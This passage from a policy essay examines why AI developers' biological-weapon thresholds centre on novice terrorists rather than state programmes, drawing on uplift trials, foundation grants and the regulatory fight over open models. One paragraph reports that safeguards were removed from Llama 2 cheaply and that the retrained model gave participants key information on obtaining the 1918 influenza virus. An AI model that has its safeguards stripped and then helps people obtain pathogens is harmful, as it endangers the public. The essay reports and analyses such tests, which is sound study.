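A trial of state programmes would also have too few subjects. Righetti's laboratory test is meant to detect a gain of ten percentage points among science graduates, such as a rise from 1% to 11%. By the standard formula, a trial needs roughly 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. In his scenario for more capable AI, PhD biologists rise from 20% to 40%, which would take roughly 80 people in each group to detect. Hiring 160 experienced biologists for months would be expensive but possible. The subjects in a trial of state programmes would be governments, and the State Department's biological chapter has separate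 sections on only four.

Difficulty of measurement therefore explains the neglect of states much better than the neglect of experts. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial that compared 50 biologists who had PhDs with 50 students on written tasks. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the experts had a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions, so the results don't establish who benefits more. But the trial does show that a company can test experts.

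Measurement also fits the dates poorly as an explanation for the original choice. OpenAI based its first judgement about untrained attackers, in March 2023, on the work of specialists who had probed GPT-4. No company had yet published a trial of novices. Anthropic later listed state programmes in its thresholds for eleven months, although it had no way to test one directly. Measurement is a more plausible reason why the focus on novices has lasted, because each new trial of students gives companies more data about them.

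Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the British biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson make a related argument about secrecy in a TIME article, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026). They describe the field as "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model", which they think leaves threats from states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. They also argue that tests for pandemic viruses reveal little about chemical weapons, explosives or germs that don't spread between people.

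Hersman and Nelson's explanation is that the people who need to work together are separated. AI companies and their advisers lack classified intelligence on what states and terrorists are doing. Governments lack the companies' knowledge of the models and their data on suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson suspect that the lack of classified data is also part of why some companies have retreated from safety commitments. They want teams with security clearances, drawn from both sides. They say the companies have shown leadership and were probably driven by both genuine concern and the risk of legal liability, and they don't accuse them of choosing the threat for convenience.

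Liability could also be a reason to focus on amateurs, though Hersman and Nelson don't argue this. If a subscriber used a chatbot to plan an attack, the victims could sue the company that made it. They would have a much weaker case against the company if a foreign government had trained its own model.

Secrecy can't explain everything that Hersman and Nelson object to. A company needs secret intelligence to judge how much a model would help a particular state programme, but it doesn't need any to list state programmes as a threat, as Anthropic did and Meta still does in general terms. Little about Aum Shinrikyo or Islamic State is secret, so a lack of clearances is a poor reason for neglecting organised terrorist groups. The proposed partnership would also need staff in government. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the White House's specialist biosecurity staff had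 shrunk rapidly after Trump returned to office. Three former officials told the newspaper that at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity.

Al Mauroni made a different complaint in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, his reply to Hersman and Nelson. He wrote that nobody is willing to name the particular governments or terrorist groups that could make such weapons with AI and would want to. This is close to the diplomatic charge, but he doesn't explain the reluctance. He also doubts that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would use AI for this, since anthrax and other old agents would serve them well enough. So he accepts part of the technical case for not worrying about states, but he also rejects the worry about loners.

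### The specialists and their funders

The idea of an amateur releasing a plague existed before AI companies adopted it. Nouri and Chyba warned about small groups in 2008, and Bostrom warned about apocalyptic individuals in 2019. By the time chatbots became capable, a small community of biosecurity specialists and catastrophic-risk researchers was ready to advise the people building them.

Much of that community's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its grant records, it gave the RAND Corporation $14 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, who assigned the money to biosecurity. It also gave $4 million over three years to SecureBio, which later advised Anthropic on how someone might misuse a model. It gave $264,000 to Kevin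 Esvelt's group at MIT, whose class ran the 2023 exercise in which students asked chatbots about pandemic viruses, and $198,000 for a Stanford biosecurity workshop that congressional staff attended.

Journalists have focused on Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises a Politico investigation which found that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation each had one. A fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics told Politico that the network steered Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now.

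The fellowships ran through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their views.

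Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, about President Biden's executive order on AI. Cruz pointed out that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress a month earlier, and that RAND staff had reportedly supplied drafts, especially for section 4. RAND said it had offered initial recommendations on some provisions. Cruz also cited Matheny's seat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, though Matheny had left it the previous December to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work. Most of the letter was about censorship, and none of it was about biology. The order's phrase about "non-experts" is in section 3, the definitions section, so even a large RAND role in section 4 wouldn't show that RAND wrote that phrase.

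Some people inside the network agree that it has had influence. An Open Philanthropy staff member credited most of the concrete progress on worst-case AI risks to dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. He made the claim in *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. His examples included the EU's code of practice, chip export controls, and the companies' scaling policies, which contain the biological thresholds.

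These records are good evidence that a few people and one foundation helped put biological weapons on the agenda, but weak evidence about who chose the lone terrorist as the threat model. The grants were for "biosecurity and pandemic preparedness", and most work on preparedness is equally useful whoever releases the pathogen.

The foundation's philosophy may also explain the choice. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the foundation took up AI safety because a low probability of a very large outcome justified the attention. Someone who thinks that way will worry more about a pandemic than about anthrax, and a government has more reason than a suicidal individual to avoid starting a pandemic. Berger also prefers neglected problems, which he gave as a reason for not spending more on American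 democracy. The same preference could lead a funder to leave state weapons programmes to intelligence agencies. But each step in this reasoning is also part of the technical case for the lone-terrorist model, so it doesn't show a bias unless the technical case is wrong.

The network has been outspoken about China. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses think tanks linked to effective altruism of pushing a hawkish agenda in the Biden White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Ben Buchanan, whose research centre at Georgetown University relied almost entirely on Open Philanthropy's funding, moved to the White House and helped design the limits on chip exports to China. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which supported those limits. Buchanan told the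 newspaper that he had complied with every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper also cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them.

The foundation's grantees also don't always say what suits the companies. Ryan Greenblatt criticised Anthropic for weakening its security standard, and he works at Redwood Research, which the foundation helped to start and gave $36 million in November 2025. RAND, another grantee, published the exercise in which teams planning an attack did no better with a language model than without one.

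Future funding may create a stronger conflict of interest, because much of it will come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that independent scrutiny of AI could come to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Berger says his foundation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But that money arrives too late to explain a threat model from 2023.

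### Competition with open models

Fear of amateurs hurts companies that publish their model weights more than companies that keep them private, because a company can't enforce classifiers or account bans on a downloaded model. The difference would be smaller if the feared attacker were a state, since a state might steal a closed model or train its own. A closed-model company looking for an argument against its open rivals would therefore do best to emphasize amateurs.

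The argument over open models and bioterrorism began in the autumn of 2023. At a closed Senate forum that September, the technology critic Tristan Harris reportedly said that his team had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 in a few hours for $800, and that the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find such information online.

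A month later Esvelt's group published the results of an exercise in which participants asked two versions of Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused, but one retrained to drop its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. Defenders of open models soon pointed out that the exercise had no comparison group with only the internet, so it couldn't show how much the model had added. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of heavy lobbying, and warned that spreading fear would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta was giving its models away, so he had a commercial interest too.

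The best-known version of the charge came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser. On October 14, 2025, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. He was replying to a post in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had called AI a "real and mysterious creature" (Nextgov, 2025, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*).

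According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Amodei published a statement that described Anthropic's work with the government and called for a national standard. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had sided with Anthropic.

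Sacks's charge was about regulation in general, so applying it to the biological threat model extends it. Three months earlier, he had signed the White House's AI Action Plan, which warned that malicious actors could use AI to make pathogens and also encouraged open models. He evidently thought someone could take the biological danger seriously without wanting Anthropic's rules.

By August 2026 neither side had moved far. Sacks, who had left his White House post, said that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the American offices that license drivers, and would leave models waiting for approval while China raced ahead. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Sacks summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei considered the most advanced AI too powerful to release widely, while his own side considered it too powerful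 to leave in a few hands.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. He said many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training spending, or applied only to the most advanced models. He wanted rules that left room for open weights while addressing their particular risks. Kahn mostly sided with him, but conceded that big companies usually find it easier to comply with regulation. Kahn did not mention biology in his account of the exchange.

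Exemptions for small firms don't fully answer the charge. Anthropic's most important rival may be a large company that publishes its model weights, and such a company couldn't meet a requirement to monitor users, however much it earned. A small start-up building on an open model would also be hurt if the model's publisher stopped releasing new versions.

The timing counts against competition with open models as the original motive. OpenAI's outside experts began testing GPT-4 in August 2022, when no open model came close to it and six months before Meta released the first Llama to researchers. Companies that publish their models' weights have also come to share the concern. Meta issued its own biological thresholds in February 2025, when it was the leading American publisher of open models. That August, OpenAI released two open models after retraining copies for biological misuse as a test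 and concluding that they stayed below its High threshold. The threshold may still help closed companies as open models improve, because a model that crossed it could not safely be released for anyone to download.

### A villain people can picture

When Kaplan explained the safeguards on Opus 4, he said the company couldn't rule out "uplifting a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh". McVeigh killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995, and almost every American reader would recognise his name.

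McVeigh is an odd example of Anthropic's threat model. Unlike the science graduate in the policy, he had no degree, and he had help from a friend, Terry Nichols. He attacked a federal building because he hated the federal government, which is a poor motive for releasing a virus that would infect everyone. Kaplan was presumably using him as an example of a determined attacker who would choose something deadlier than a truck bomb if he could. Kaplan told Perrigo that most things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID had killed millions.

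The remark soon appeared in arguments about government policy. In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, a February 2026 article in War on the Rocks, which defence officials read, Nabi (2026) quoted it as evidence that AI had changed the biological threat. He proposed compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA and government evaluation of powerful biological design tools before release. He wanted evaluators to consider, among other things, misuse by people "with limited technical expertise". Nabi also worried about hostile states. He complained that the 2022 national biodefence strategy acknowledged weapons programmes in four countries but didn't discuss how to trace an attack to its source, which he blamed on a habit of treating natural pandemics and deliberate attacks as a single problem.

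Physical props work in a similar way. Hersman and Nelson describe how Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a sealed container of test tubes to a 2023 briefing for White House officials. He told them the tubes held ingredients for a pandemic and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. William Cohen had done much the same with a bag of sugar in 1997.

Individuals are also easier to legislate against than states, since criminal law applies to people, and a government can order a DNA company to check its customers but has no such power over a rival's army. Yet lawmakers have written AI rules without specifying a lone terrorist. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines the biological danger as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, without specifying who receives the help. The EU's code of practice refers only to malicious actors.

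Public appeal is the hardest of the four explanations to prove, because vivid examples show how people explain a decision they have already made. Kaplan gave his interview more than a year and a half after Anthropic adopted its first policy, and that policy's example of misuse included governments. It also isn't obvious that a loner frightens people more than a foreign enemy does. Amodei's warnings about China have been at least as prominent as his warnings about plague, and it is easier to win votes in Washington on China.

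The simplicity of the lone-terrorist model can also make it easier to criticize. Mauroni, replying to Hersman and Nelson, mostly attacks the idea of a "disturbed, angry loner with a high school degree" and asks why such a person wouldn't just buy a rifle at a gun show. That objection is fair if the terrorist is someone like McVeigh, but weaker if the terrorist is the science graduate in Anthropic's policy.

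### Explanations that fit the same facts

| Fact | Explanations that fit it | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Most developers' biological policies put novices first | All four, as well as the technical case and the engineering charge | None |
| OpenAI's specialists were testing GPT-4 by August 2022 | Specialists' influence, the technical case | Competition with open models |
| Anthropic listed state programmes for eleven months | Specialists' influence, the technical case | Measurement |
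| OpenAI tested PhD biologists in 2024 but kept its lower threshold for novices | Specialists' influence, competition, public appeal, the technical case | Measurement |
| Kaplan chose McVeigh as his example | Public appeal, sincere worry about terrorists | None |

The explanation that amateurs were chosen because they are easy to test is almost impossible to separate from the charge that they were chosen because engineering can stop them. Amateurs use the public chatbot as ordinary customers, which makes them easy to test and also lets classifiers and account screening work on them. The competition explanation is hard to separate from the engineering one too, because a publisher of open weights can't use the safeguards that stop amateurs. All three explanations lead to the same policy, whichever one the writers had in mind.

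The influence of the specialists is even harder to separate from the technical case. A specialist who accepted that case would have advised the companies to prioritize the threat from novices, and a funder who accepted it would have supported that specialist. These meetings and grants would have produced the same thresholds whether or not the technical case was right.

Public appeal could have played a part alongside any of the other explanations, since a company that feared amateurs for sound reasons would still choose a name that people recognised. Notes from the GPT-4 testing in 2022 and the drafting of Anthropic's first policy in 2023 might distinguish between some of these explanations, by showing who first proposed the untrained attacker and whether anyone mentioned open models, testing or the press. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such notes.
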